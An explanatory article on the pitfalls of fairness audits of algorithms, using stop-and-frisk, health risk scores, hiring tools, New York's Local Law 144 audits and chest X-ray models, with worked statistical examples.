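An auditor who checks the loan officers' own decisions learns even less from approved applicants. Everyone recorded as creditworthy got a loan, so the true positive rate is 100 percent in both groups. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) shows formally that the gap between groups, measured this way, is always zero, however the officers behaved.

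### Stop and frisk

Kallus and Zhou tested the idea on records from New York's stop-and-frisk programme, which let police stop people in public on reasonable suspicion. Officers made about 600,000 stops in 2011, and around 90 percent of stops turned up no evidence of a crime. The records cover only people the police stopped.

The experiment used a hypothetical model that tells police whom to search for weapons, a logistic regression trained on the stops. Kallus and Zhou adjusted it in two ways. One version targets innocent people at the same rate in every racial group. The other satisfies equalized odds, so it also misses people with weapons at the same rate in every group. Kallus and Zhou then estimated how each version would treat New Yorkers in general.

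| | Innocent people targeted, first version | Innocent people targeted, equalized odds | People with weapons missed, equalized odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop data, every group | 11% | 14% | 20% |
| City, White | 11% | 15% | 22% |
| City, Black | 14% | 17% | 15% |
| City, Black Hispanic | 15% | 19% | 15% |
| City, Other | 16% | 17% | 18% |
| City, White Hispanic | 20% | 22% | 12% |

Both versions would pass an audit on the stop data. Across the city, the first would target innocent White Hispanic people nearly twice as often as innocent White people. The second has smaller differences between groups in how often it targets innocent people, but it would miss armed White people more often than armed people in any other group.

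The citywide figures are estimates, since police did not search everyone in the city. Kallus and Zhou compared the stops with census data on who lives in each police precinct, then gave more weight to stops of people from underrepresented combinations of race and precinct. They assumed that, among people of the same race in the same precinct, those who were stopped resemble those who weren't in all other respects, including the officers' recorded reasons for suspicion. That is hard to believe, because most pedestrians give officers no reason for suspicion. Within each racial group, the weights change only the mix of precincts. The differences in the table therefore reflect where police made their stops and leave out any bias in whom they stopped within a precinct.

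### When prejudice makes a model more lenient

Kallus and Zhou describe their result as "bias in, bias out". In *Bias In, Bias Out?*, Rambachan and Roth (2019) argue that the opposite can happen if decision-makers act on information they don't record.

Suppose officers search people partly because of behaviour that the data doesn't record. The people they search are riskier than their records suggest, so a model trained on searches overestimates the risk of everyone with similar records. If officers are biased against Black pedestrians and search them on weaker grounds, the Black people in the data are more like Black pedestrians in general, and the model overestimates their risk by less. In hiring, a manager biased against Black applicants hires only those who impress in ways a CV doesn't show, so a model trained on the manager's hires predicts better performance for Black applicants.

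Rambachan and Roth call this "bias reversal" and simulated it with New York stop records from 2008 to 2013. They hid the officers' stated reasons from the model and dropped selected searches from the data to mimic different degrees of prejudice. As the simulated prejudice grew, the model placed fewer Black people in the top half of predicted risk. When the model instead predicted who would be searched, or counted everyone who wasn't searched as carrying nothing, the result flipped and the model reproduced the prejudice.

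The two papers' findings are compatible. Kallus and Zhou's experiment equalises error rates among the selected people and assumes the records contain all relevant information. Rambachan and Roth study a model without a fairness adjustment, trained on the choices of people who knew more than the records show. They also don't claim the more lenient model is fair. In the hiring case, more prejudice makes the predictions for Black applicants less accurate, and an audit of past hires would miss the error.

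### A label that stands for something else

US health systems use commercial risk scores to choose patients for care-management programmes, which offer dedicated nurses and extra appointments to people with complex needs. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used score at a large academic hospital, using records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. For the programme, the hospital automatically identified patients with scores above the 97th percentile and referred those above the 55th to their doctors for consideration.

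The programme was for people with the greatest health needs, but its score predicted the cost of a patient's care the following year. Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. To explain the gap, Obermeyer and colleagues point to barriers such as transport and work, and to distrust and discrimination in the health system. A model that predicts costs accurately will therefore rate a Black patient as less needy than an equally sick White one. At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients 3.8. Blood pressure, diabetes and kidney tests also showed that Black patients were in worse health than White patients with the same score.

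An audit against the cost label would have found almost no difference in costs between Black and White patients with the same score. At the median score, the next year's costs averaged $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. In the top 5 percent of scores, the averages were $35,541 and $34,059. The score was well calibrated for costs in both groups, and a larger sample would only have confirmed this.

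An equalized odds audit can also miss the problem. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 people in each of two groups need help. In group A, all 200 have high costs. In group B, only 120 do, because the other 80 can't get to a doctor. The model flags 80 percent of people with high costs and 5 percent of everyone else in both groups, so it passes an equalized odds audit that uses high costs as the label. But among people who need help, it flags 160 of 200 in group A (80 percent) and only 100 of 200 in group B (50 percent): 96 of the 120 with high costs and 4 of the 80 without. If access to care were better elsewhere and 180 of group B's 200 had high costs, the gap would be 7.5 points instead of 30, but the audit results would be the same.

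In the study's best-known figure, Black patients' share of those automatically identified for the programme would rise from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) presents this as the effect of replacing the cost label, but it comes from a simulation that used no new label. Obermeyer and colleagues swapped healthier White patients just above the threshold for sicker Black patients just below it until the patients at the threshold were equally healthy. When they trained new models on different labels, Black patients made up 14.1 percent of the highest-risk group with total cost as the label, 21.0 percent with avoidable cost, and 26.7 percent with active chronic conditions. Changing the label from total cost to chronic conditions therefore nearly doubled the share but left it far below 46.5 percent.

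The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. A new label that combined health and cost cut this excess by 84 percent. Measuring the excess required data on health as well as cost. Ragnedda and Ruiu argue that an audit should name the proxies a system uses and explain why they represent the goal. That would have allowed people to challenge the use of cost as a proxy, but it would not have revealed the size of the excess.

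### Getting the missing outcomes, or assuming them

The most direct remedy for selection is to accept some people at random. Suppose the lender in the first example had also approved a random one in ten of the applicants its officers rejected. That would have added about 20 creditworthy people to the records in group A and 60 in group B. If the audit counts each of these people ten times, to represent the nine others like them who were not approved, it recovers the true rates of 60 and 30 percent. Without the weights, it would still give 73 and 65 percent.

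*Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) used a micro-lender's data on applicants who were given loans at random. It found that tests on previously accepted clients gave misleading results, although it studied accuracy and profit rather than gaps between groups. Few credit-scoring studies have had such data. To collect it, a lender must select applicants by chance alone and absorb the extra defaults. Police could hardly justify random searches to collect similar data.

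When an outcome exists but hasn't been recorded, an auditor can collect more labels. Gao and Gronsbell (2025), in *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference*, combine a small labelled sample with predicted outcomes for a large unlabelled one. This roughly halved the variance of the estimates in two medical audits. The method lets auditors use fewer labels, but the labelled sample still has to represent the population, and the labels have to measure the right thing.

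Without new outcomes, the auditor has to assume something about the missing ones. Reweighting, as in the stop-and-frisk study, assumes that they are missing at random. That assumption fails in an example from Kozodoi and colleagues, in which staff reject an applicant because of a court judgment that the scoring data don't include. Reweighting also needs some people of every kind in the data. In the lending example, no one in group B with a score below 60 ever got a loan, so there is nobody to give more weight to.

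Another option is to predict the missing outcomes, but Valdrighi and colleagues show that prediction errors directly affect the measured gap between groups. If a lender rejects 60 percent of group B and underestimates the rejected applicants' repayment rate by 10 points, its estimate for the whole group is 6 points too low.

*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) compares what an auditor can learn with and without an assumption about how people were selected. If outcomes are missing at random and everyone had some chance of selection, the auditor can get a single answer from the data. With no assumption about selection, the auditor can get only a range, which can be very wide. Suppose the loan officers had rejected 800 people in group A and 1,700 in group B. Depending on how many of them would have repaid, the adjusted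 model's true positive rate could be from 38 to 75 percent in A and from 14 to 75 percent in B, so the auditor couldn't tell which group the model favours.

Sensitivity analysis estimates how much the missing information would have to matter to change the conclusion. Byun, Sam and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Fairness under Unobserved Confounding*, studied racial inequity in who received the Covid drug Paxlovid. They found that unrecorded risk factors could not explain the inequity if they were only as strong as important recorded ones. An auditor still has to judge whether a stronger risk factor went unrecorded.

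The same approach works for labels. In *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020) returned to COMPAS, where the label is a new arrest, used as a stand-in for reoffending. For simplicity, they assumed that there were no false arrests and that the records missed reoffending only among white defendants. In the Broward County data, 39 percent of white defendants were recorded as reoffending. If they actually reoffended as often as Black defendants, another 12 percent of white defendants reoffended without being arrested. Under that assumption, the actual false positive rate for white defendants is between 4 and 29 percent, compared with 23 percent in the records. The share of white reoffenders whom COMPAS rated low risk is between 37 and 60 percent, compared with 48 percent in the records. Fogliato and colleagues also prove that hidden reoffending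 cannot narrow the racial gaps in both error rates at once, and for most ways of distributing it, the disparities are larger than the records show.

In the worst case, a small share of wrong labels and missing people can greatly distort a fairness measure. Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *The Fragility of Fairness*, took a model adjusted for equalized odds on the Adult income data and allowed up to 5 percent of labels to be wrong and 5 percent of people to be missing. The largest possible gap between groups reached the maximum the measure allows. This can happen because the measure may depend on few records. If a group makes up a fifth of the data and a fifth of its members have the outcome, those members are only 4 percent of all records, so errors in 5 percent could affect every one of them. Real errors are unlikely to be so concentrated, and an auditor who knows something about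 how they arise can narrow the range of possible gaps.

Across 14 standard datasets, Fawkes and colleagues found demographic parity the least sensitive to these faults and predictive parity the most. Demographic parity is robust largely because it ignores outcomes. An audit of the care-management score's selection rates would have avoided the misleading cost label, but it couldn't have shown that the Black patients the score selected were sicker than the White ones.

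## Pooled audits and small groups: the evidence from hiring

Employers rarely learn how well a rejected applicant would have done the job, so hiring audits usually compare selection rates instead of error rates. The auditor still has to decide which applications to pool. Many employers buy the same screening tool, and pooling all their applicants can give a very different result from auditing each employer separately.

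Suppose a vendor screens applicants for a warehouse and a bank.

| | Group A selected | Group B selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 160 of 200 (80%) | 480 of 800 (60%) | 0.75 |
| Bank | 320 of 800 (40%) | 60 of 200 (30%) | 0.75 |
| Pooled | 480 of 1,000 (48%) | 540 of 1,000 (54%) | 0.89 |

Group B does badly enough at both employers to fail the four-fifths rule. In the pooled data, B has the higher selection rate and the ratio passes. This reversal, known as Simpson's paradox, happens because most of group B applied to the warehouse, which selects more people from both groups. The pooled selection rate of group *g* is

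$$s_g=\sum_j w_{gj}\,s_{gj}$$

where $s_{gj}$ is the group's selection rate at employer *j* and $w_{gj}$ is the share of the group's applications that go there. The weights differ between the groups, so the pooled rates reflect where people applied as well as how the model treated them. Pooling can also create a gap that exists at no employer, just as uneven use of two imaging devices created one in the earlier example.

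### One vendor, 1,746 positions

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana et al., 2026) uses four years of records from pymetrics, a company that screened job applicants by how they played online games. The games measure traits such as planning, altruism and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees in the role from those of random people in its database. The model then gave each applicant a score from 0 to 1, and the study counts a score above 0.5 as a recommendation. Positions drew about 2,400 applications on average, so an employer was unlikely to consider anyone the model didn't recommend.

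The records cover 4,197,168 applications from 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022. Overall, the models recommended 58.3 percent of White applicants, 56.8 percent of Hispanic applicants, 53.3 percent of Asian applicants and 52.5 percent of Black applicants. The impact ratio for Black applicants is 52.5/58.3, or 0.90, which passes the four-fifths rule. Researchers at pymetrics reached the same conclusion in an earlier analysis.

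Bommasani and colleagues object to pooling because US guidelines judge each job separately. They point out that pooled rates for men and women could match even if a vendor's models recommended only men as doctors and only women as nurses. They therefore repeated the analysis for each position, and counted adverse impact only where the ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant. They also corrected for the large number of positions tested, to remove results likely to be due to chance.

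| Group | Positions analysed | Adverse impact before correction | Adverse impact after correction | Share of the group's applications that went to those positions (after correction) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 772 | 136 (17.6%) | 82 (10.6%) | 25.9% |
| Asian | 883 | 75 (8.5%) | 47 (5.3%) | 14.7% |
| Hispanic | 748 | 46 (6.1%) | 6 (0.8%) | 1.6% |
| White | 877 | 17 (1.9%) | 4 (0.5%) | 0.8% |

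Black applicants sent 39,986 applications to the 82 positions and would have received 11,513 more recommendations at the rate of the most selected group, an average gap of 29 percentage points. Grouping positions by occupation hid nearly all of this. Architecture and engineering was the only occupation where the overall ratio fell below 0.8, at 0.65 for Black applicants and 0.79 for Asian applicants, and those figures come from ten positions or fewer.

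The study's tables also give an "aggregate" impact ratio of 0.839 for Black applicants and 0.962 for White applicants. These can't come from the pooled rates, because White applicants have the highest pooled rate, so their ratio would be 1. They are probably averages of the ratios at individual positions, where White applicants were not always the most selected group. The two calculations generally give different results. In the example of the warehouse and the bank, group B's average ratio is 0.75, but its pooled ratio is 1. In this study, the ratios pass under both calculations.

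The models may have treated groups unequally at some positions because they learned from current employees and then scored applicants, who may differ from employees in ways that vary by group. Pymetrics tried to remove adverse impact from each model before releasing it, and outside researchers in a study that pymetrics funded confirmed that it had constrained the seven models they inspected. But a model can meet such a constraint on the people used to build it and fail it on the people who apply. This explanation is plausible, but Bommasani and colleagues don't offer it. They could not see how pymetrics developed the models, and they don't report how selection rates during training compared with those among applicants.

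About 60 percent of applicants have no recorded race, partly because employers decided whether pymetrics could ask. The study also left out positions where fewer than 30 applicants had reported their race. As a result, it has no findings on Black applicants for 974 of the 1,746 positions. Bommasani and colleagues expect they have undercounted the adverse impact. They very likely have undercounted the number of people affected, but the share of positions affected could be higher or lower than 10.6 percent if employers that collect race data differ from those that don't.

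The study covers one vendor with an unusual method, and it applies a US standard to applicants from around the world, with London the most common city. Bommasani and colleagues had no independent measure of applicants' ability, so they can't tell whether a less discriminatory model would have served the employers equally well. They also don't know whom the employers hired. In the US, adverse impact can prompt an investigation but doesn't prove that an employer broke the law.

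Forty-two of the models screened applicants for more than one company, so two employers could use the same model and get different audit results because their applicants differed. Among people who applied to ten positions, 4 percent were recommended for none of them, which is more than independent decisions would produce. Comparing groups would not reveal this effect of sharing a vendor.

### Barcelona's employment agency

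A second large audit, *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026), studied both people and software at Barcelona Activa, the city's public employment service. The service's analysts search for candidates on a commercial platform, TalentClue, and send shortlists to employers. The data contain about 497,000 candidate-vacancy pairs from September 2017 to September 2022. Women made up 51.5 percent of registered candidates and 49.8 percent of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. Shortlisting rates varied much more by type of job.

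| Vacancies | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary below €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.01 |
| Salary €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.79 |
| Salary above €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |
| Part-time | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |
| Full-time | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |

Galdón-Clavell presents this as overall parity hiding unequal treatment. The comparison is inexact because the parity is in hiring and the gaps are in shortlisting, an earlier stage. Overall shortlisting rates were not equal either. Men's rate was about 6.5 percentage points higher than women's in 2017 and 1.3 points higher in 2022, while the overall rate fell from about 18 to 9 percent. Those figures imply that the ratio of women's rate to men's was roughly 0.7 in 2017 and 0.87 in 2022. An audit of shortlisting would therefore have failed the service in 2017 and passed it in 2022, although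 Galdón-Clavell found no record of retraining or any deliberate change.

The records don't include qualifications or experience, and 24 percent of them don't list gender, so the audit can't separate the effects of the platform, the analysts and the candidates. It also found no candidates aged 55 or over, an age group that makes up 15.6 percent of the city's labour force. People in this group may never have registered, or someone may have removed their records from the data. An impact ratio can't reveal this absence, because a group with no members has no selection rate.

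### New York's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers from using an automated tool to screen applicants or candidates for promotion unless an independent auditor has checked the tool within the past year. Auditors may pool data from several employers. The employer must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The city has enforced the law since July 2023.

Under the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), the auditor divides the selection rate for each sex, each race or ethnicity, and each combination of the two by the rate for the most selected category. If the tool gives scores, the auditor instead uses the "scoring rate", the share of a category that scores above the median of the whole sample. There is no pass mark. The department's FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), confirms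 that the law requires no specific action whatever the result, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

The median can be a poor guide to what an employer does. Suppose two groups of equal size have scores that follow bell curves, with averages a fifth of a standard deviation apart. About 54 percent of one group and 46 percent of the other score above the joint median, a ratio of 0.85. An employer that interviews only the top 10 percent takes 11.7 percent of the first group and 8.3 percent of the second, a ratio of 0.70.

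Auditors normally have to use historical data, meaning records from real use of the tool. *§ 5-302 Data Requirements*, in the Rules of the City of New York, lets an employer that has never used the tool rely entirely on other employers' records. An employer that has used it may rely on a pooled audit if it contributes its own records, but the rule sets no minimum share. The pooled employers don't have to be hiring for the same type of position. If there is too little historical data for a "statistically significant" audit, the auditor may use test data from another source. The department's guidance doesn't define statistical significance or set any requirements for test data.

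The pymetrics models could have passed an audit in this form, since their pooled ratios were all above 0.8. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that auditors report each position separately, and note that the city's worked example appears to merge several employers' applicants.

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, and only about 2 percent of Fortune 500 companies had published one. Three quarters of the reports used historical data, 16 percent used test data, and the rest didn't make clear which they used. One auditor had produced test scores with a random number generator and another had used test data that gave every group the same selection rate, so neither result has any evident connection to how the tool treats real applicants.

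The audits with historical data were often hard to interpret too. Gerchick and colleagues could rarely tell how much of the data came from the employer that published the report, and in 62 percent of audits they couldn't identify the job. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington published some identical figures for tools from the vendor HireVue, probably because the reports drew on the same analyses. The law allows that, but a job applicant reading one of these reports learns little about the company that posted it.

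In 83 percent of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was missing. To see how much this could matter, Gerchick and colleagues supposed that all *x* applicants with missing data belonged to one group. If the tool selected $a_{sel}$ of that group's $a_{app}$ known applicants, the true selection rate lies between

$$\frac{a_{sel}}{a_{app}+x}\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{a_{sel}+x}{a_{app}+x}$$

In the city's worked example, the tool selects 170 of 390 Black applicants, for an impact ratio of 0.84, but the race or sex of another 250 applicants is unknown. Depending on who they are, the ratio could be anywhere from 0.51 to 1.27. In the real audits, the lower limit was below 0.8 for 70 percent of the ratios. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that this limit rests on an extreme assumption about the missing applicants. When they distributed those applicants among groups in the same proportions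 as the known ones, that share fell to 28 percent.

Most published ratios pass the 0.8 threshold, though many audits contain at least one that doesn't. Wright and colleagues (2024) found that 96 percent of 386 ratios in an earlier set of reports exceeded 0.8. Galdón-Clavell repeats this as 96 percent of audits, which is a different claim because each audit contains many ratios. Gerchick and colleagues found at least one ratio below 0.8 in 53 percent of audits. Wright and colleagues also found reports from only about 5 percent of 391 employers. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools fall under the law, so the missing reports don't prove widespread violations.

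The city has rarely checked compliance with its AI hiring law. The New York State Comptroller reviewed enforcement in December 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city department that enforces the law had examined the audits of 32 companies and identified one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. Three quarters of the staff's test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools never reached the department. The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, but in August 2026 the lawyers Cunningham and Witt (2026) still cited the findings as the main development concerning the law.

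### Small numbers

Auditing each position separately avoids the problem of pooling but leaves fewer people in every comparison. Suppose an employer selects 18 of 40 applicants from group B and 60 of 100 from group A. The rates are 45 and 60 percent, and the ratio is 0.75. To judge whether chance could explain such a gap, Bommasani and colleagues use a z-test:

$$z=\frac{s_A-s_B}{\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)\left(\frac{1}{n_A}+\frac{1}{n_B}\right)}}$$

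Here $\hat p$ is the selection rate of the two groups combined, 78 of 140. The denominator, 0.093, is the typical size of a gap due to chance alone, so *z* is 0.15/0.093, or 1.6. This is below the usual significance threshold of 1.96, so the employer does not fail the z-test, though it fails the four-fifths rule. With ten times as many applicants and the same rates, *z* would be 5.1, because it grows with the square root of the sample size.

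If the true long-run rates are 45 percent for group B and 60 percent for group A, an audit of 40 applicants from group B and 100 from group A finds a significant gap only a little more than a third of the time. Raising that to 80 percent takes about three times as many applicants, or 120 from group B and 300 from group A. The smaller audit can also suggest a gap that doesn't exist. If the true rate is 60 percent in both groups, group B's ratio still falls below 0.8 about 8 percent of the time.

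In very small groups, selecting one more person can change the result. The city's example includes 17 Native American women. The tool selects seven of them, for a ratio of 0.79, and selecting an eighth would raise the ratio to 0.90. New York lets auditors leave out any category that makes up less than 2 percent of the data. This removes the least reliable ratios, but Gerchick and colleagues found that many audits report no ratio for Native American or Pacific Islander applicants as a result.

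A small sample can still be enough to detect a very large gap. In Barcelona, analysts shortlisted 3.5 percent of non-binary candidates and 11.9 percent of men. About 10 of the 285 records for non-binary candidates led to a shortlist, compared with 34 at the men's rate. Galdón-Clavell reports that chance is an unlikely explanation but treats the size of the gap as uncertain. I would be a little more cautious, because each record pairs a candidate with a vacancy. If a few people account for many of the 285 records, the evidence is weaker than the test implies.

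Audits of error rates need even more data, because a true positive rate uses only the people who have the outcome. In a group of 400 patients with a prevalence of 5 percent, the rate depends on 20 people. If the model correctly identifies 16 of them, the estimate is 80 percent, with a margin of about 18 points either way. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, tested an audit procedure on synthetic patients with 16 diseases and 15 ways of dividing them into groups. Across these divisions, the number of diseases with a significant gap correlated at 0.56 with the size of the gap, and at 0.78 with its size relative to the smallest gap the sample could reliably detect. This result is close to what the arithmetic requires, but it is a useful reminder that auditors who report "no significant gap" should also state how large a gap they could have found.

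### Testing many groups at once

An auditor who splits the data also runs more tests, and each test can produce a false alarm. If Black applicants had been treated no differently in any of the 772 positions in the pymetrics study, tests at the 5 percent significance level would still have flagged about 39 positions by chance.

Bommasani and colleagues used the Benjamini-Hochberg correction. Each test has a p-value, the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if there is no real difference. The auditor sorts the *m* p-values from smallest to largest and compares the *k*th with a limit of 0.05 × *k*/*m*. The largest p-value at or below its limit is significant, and so are all the smaller ones. Suppose five positions have p-values of 0.001, 0.008, 0.020, 0.045 and 0.30. The limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so the first three results are significant. Without the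 correction, the fourth would be too. If the tests are independent, no more than 5 percent of the significant results should be false alarms on average.

New York does not require such a test, and the second worked example in the New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's rule shows the consequences. A tool scores 168 applicants for "culture fit". The audit reports 14 combinations of sex and race, and ten have ratios below 0.8. The highest scoring rate is 75 percent, reached by 12 of 16 Hispanic men and 3 of 4 Pacific Islander men. With the z-test, only three of the ten groups differ significantly from Hispanic men, and none do after the correction. The test is rough with numbers this small, but the ratios alone would suggest that the tool is badly biased.

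Comparing every group with the one that has the highest selection rate creates another problem, which the correction doesn't solve. The auditor picks that top group from the same data used to measure the gaps, and its high rate is partly luck, so the gaps tend to be too large. This effect grows with the number of groups compared. It may explain part of another result from the pymetrics study. When Bommasani and colleagues split applicants by both race and sex, 43.8 percent of Black women's applications went to positions with adverse impact on Black women.

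Cherian and Candès (2024) compare each group with a common target instead, often the average for the whole population. As Tang and colleagues present their definition, the disparity for group *G* is

$$\epsilon_G=\mathbb{E}[M\mid G]-\theta$$

where *M* is any measure taken on each person, such as whether the model selected them or made a mistake about them, and *θ* is the target. The auditor can then do two different things. Flagging means finding the groups whose disparity exceeds a tolerance, with a correction for the number of groups tested. Certification means testing whether the disparities of all the groups together are compatible with zero. Cherian and Candès rely on the bootstrap, which Tang and colleagues replace with a formula that is much faster on large datasets. Applied to COMPAS, their method flagged Black men under 25 for an unusually high rate of positive predictions.

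Comparing each group with the average can also mislead. If 90 percent of people belong to a group with a selection rate of 60 percent, and the other 10 percent have a rate of 40 percent, the average is 58 percent. The disparity is then 2 points for the large group and 18 for the small one, although the gap between the two groups is 20 points. Like the ranges in the Boston audit, the statistical guarantees cover only chance variation in sampling, not a different set of applicants.

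### Searching for subgroups

All of these methods need a list of groups, but software can search for groups that nobody thought to list. SliceFinder and SliceLine, for example, look for combinations of recorded traits, such as sex and education, where a model makes unusually large errors. Both work with categories, so an auditor first has to divide a trait such as age into bands, and badly chosen bands can hide a small group.

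Debelak (2026), in *FairTree*, avoids bands by adapting a method that psychologists use to find exam questions that are unfair to some test-takers. The algorithm sorts people by age, takes each person's prediction error minus the average error, and adds these up from the youngest person to the oldest. For *n* people, with errors $R_{(i)}$ in order of age, average $\bar R$ and standard deviation $\hat\sigma$, the running total after a fraction *t* of them is

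$$W(t)=\frac{1}{\hat\sigma\sqrt n}\sum_{i=1}^{\lfloor nt\rfloor}\left(R_{(i)}-\bar R\right)$$

If the errors are unrelated to age, the running total stays near zero. If the model overestimates younger people and underestimates older ones, the total climbs and then falls back. When the peak exceeds 1.358, the threshold for the 5 percent level, the algorithm splits the data at that age and repeats the search within each part. A second run on the squared errors finds groups for whom the predictions are right on average but less reliable. Because one test covers every possible split by age, the auditor doesn't have to run hundreds of separate tests.

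Like the other methods here, the search needs enough people. Suppose predictions are 0.2 too high for the younger half and 0.2 too low for the older half, and the errors have a standard deviation of 1. With 200 people, the expected peak is about 1.41, just above the threshold. With 100 people, it is 1.0, and the audit will usually miss the problem. In Debelak's simulations, the method kept false alarms at a satisfactory level and found more of the real differences than a version based on random reshuffling. However, it can only find groups defined by recorded traits, and it may miss a group that is common among future applicants but rare in the audit data.

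### Overall figures that are not averages

An overall selection rate is the average of the groups' rates, weighted by group size. An overall true positive rate is also an average, weighted by the number of people with the outcome in each group. So if either overall rate is good, at least one group's rate must be at least as good. Some common measures in medicine don't work this way.

Roy and colleagues calculate expected calibration error by sorting people into bins of similar predicted risk and averaging the absolute difference between predicted and observed rates. Suppose a bin with a predicted risk of 20 percent contains equal numbers from two groups, and the outcome occurs in 30 percent of one group and 10 percent of the other. The error is 10 points in each group and zero overall. If the bins are the same for each group and for the pooled data, the overall error cannot exceed the average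 of the groups' errors, so pooling can make a model look better calibrated but not worse.

AUROC can move in either direction. It compares every person who has the outcome with every person who doesn't, including pairs from different groups. A subgroup's AUROC uses only the pairs within that group. If $a_g$ is the share of all positives who belong to group *g*, and $b_h$ is the share of all negatives who belong to group *h*, then

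$$\text{AUROC}=\sum_g\sum_h a_g\,b_h\,\text{AUROC}_{gh}$$

where $\text{AUROC}_{gh}$ is the chance that a positive from *g* ranks above a negative from *h*, with ties counting as half.

Suppose two groups of equal size have prevalences of 80 and 20 percent, and a model gives everyone their group's prevalence as their risk. It can't rank people within either group, so both groups have an AUROC of 0.5. Of all the pairs of one positive and one negative in the pooled data, 64 percent have the positive in the first group and the negative in the second, and the model ranks these correctly. Another 32 percent are ties within a group, which count as half correct, and the remaining 4 percent are ranked wrongly. The overall AUROC is therefore 0.64 + 0.16, or 0.80. The overall AUROC can also be lower than that of either group. If prevalence is 50 percent in both groups, and a model ranks each group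 perfectly but scores everyone in the first above everyone in the second, both groups have an AUROC of 1 and the overall figure is 0.75.

This matters when an audit uses the overall figure as the benchmark for passing, as the Boston audit did. Under its rule, both groups in the first example would fail, even though the model ranks them equally badly. Pooling hospitals causes the same problem. A model can have a high overall AUROC because it ranks patients at a hospital with many deaths above those at a hospital with few, which doesn't help either hospital decide which of its own patients to watch.

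## Medical imaging models tested at other hospitals

Chest X-rays provide some of the best evidence on whether a fairness result at one hospital holds at another, because hospitals in several countries have released large collections labeled for the same diseases. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained thousands of models on X-rays from Boston and tested them on collections from four other places. Models that were more accurate in Boston were also more accurate elsewhere, but the fairer ones often didn't stay fairer.

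### 3,456 models

Yang and colleagues trained each model to recognise one of four things: fluid around the lungs (effusion), a collapsed lung (pneumothorax), an enlarged heart (cardiomegaly) or an X-ray with nothing wrong ("no finding"). For each of these tasks, they studied gaps by age, race, sex, and sex and race together. They used six training methods, 12 settings for each method and three random starting points, which makes 4 × 4 × 6 × 12 × 3 = 3,456 models.

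One of the six methods was ordinary training. Two others gave more weight to groups that were small or for which the model performed poorly. Another two were adversarial: a second network predicts the patient's group from the model's internal features, and training penalises the model when the prediction is correct. The last method averages successive versions of the model without regard to group.

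The fairness gap was the difference between two groups of patients in how often the model missed illness. For the three diseases, this meant the share of people with the disease whom the model missed. For "no finding", it meant how often the model labelled an ill person healthy. The study compared people aged 80 or over with those aged 18 to 40, Black patients with White patients, women with men, and Black women with White men. In Boston, the age gap reached 30 percentage points on some tasks.

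The outside collections differ a great deal from the Boston one, as the shares of images with each label show.

| Collection | Place | Images | Race recorded | No finding | Effusion | Pneumothorax | Cardiomegaly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | Boston | 357,167 | Yes | 39.8% | 20.0% | 3.4% | 14.9% |
| CheXpert | Stanford | 222,792 | Yes | 10.0% | 38.6% | 8.7% | 12.1% |
| NIH | Bethesda | 112,120 | No | 53.8% | 11.9% | 4.7% | 2.5% |
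| SIIM | Bethesda | 11,582 | No | – | – | 28.4% | – |
| PadChest | Alicante | 144,478 | No | 34.9% | 5.9% | 0.3% | 9.5% |
| VinDr | Hanoi | 6,354 | No | 41.2% | 7.5% | 0.7% | 22.6% |

### Demographic shortcuts

Neural networks can predict a patient's race, sex and age from an X-ray, and they predict race far better than radiologists do. A model trained only to find disease may therefore use the patient's demographic group as a shortcut.

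Suppose 20 percent of a hospital's older patients and 5 percent of its younger ones have an enlarged heart. An X-ray shows signs that are three times as common in people with the condition as in people without it. By Bayes' rule, the chance of an enlarged heart is 43 percent for an older patient and 14 percent for a younger one. A model that infers age from the image and flags everything above 30 percent will flag the older patient but not the younger one. Its risk figures are correct at this hospital, but it misses a larger share of the younger people who are ill. At a second hospital, 10 percent of both age groups have the condition, so any patient with the same signs has a 25 percent chance of having it, but the model still gives 43 percent for older patients and 14 percent for younger ones.

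Yang and colleagues measured how much demographic information a model held in its internal features, the numbers it computes from an image just before it predicts the disease. They froze these features and trained a simple classifier to predict the patient's group from them. The features contained a lot of demographic information on every task.

Models whose features contained more information about patients' demographic group also had larger fairness gaps. The correlation was 0.82 for "no finding" by age, 0.71 for effusion by race and 0.59 for pneumothorax by sex. Differences in prevalence between groups explain only part of the gaps. When the team rebalanced the test images so that every combination of age and race had the same prevalence, some gaps shrank, but significant ones remained.

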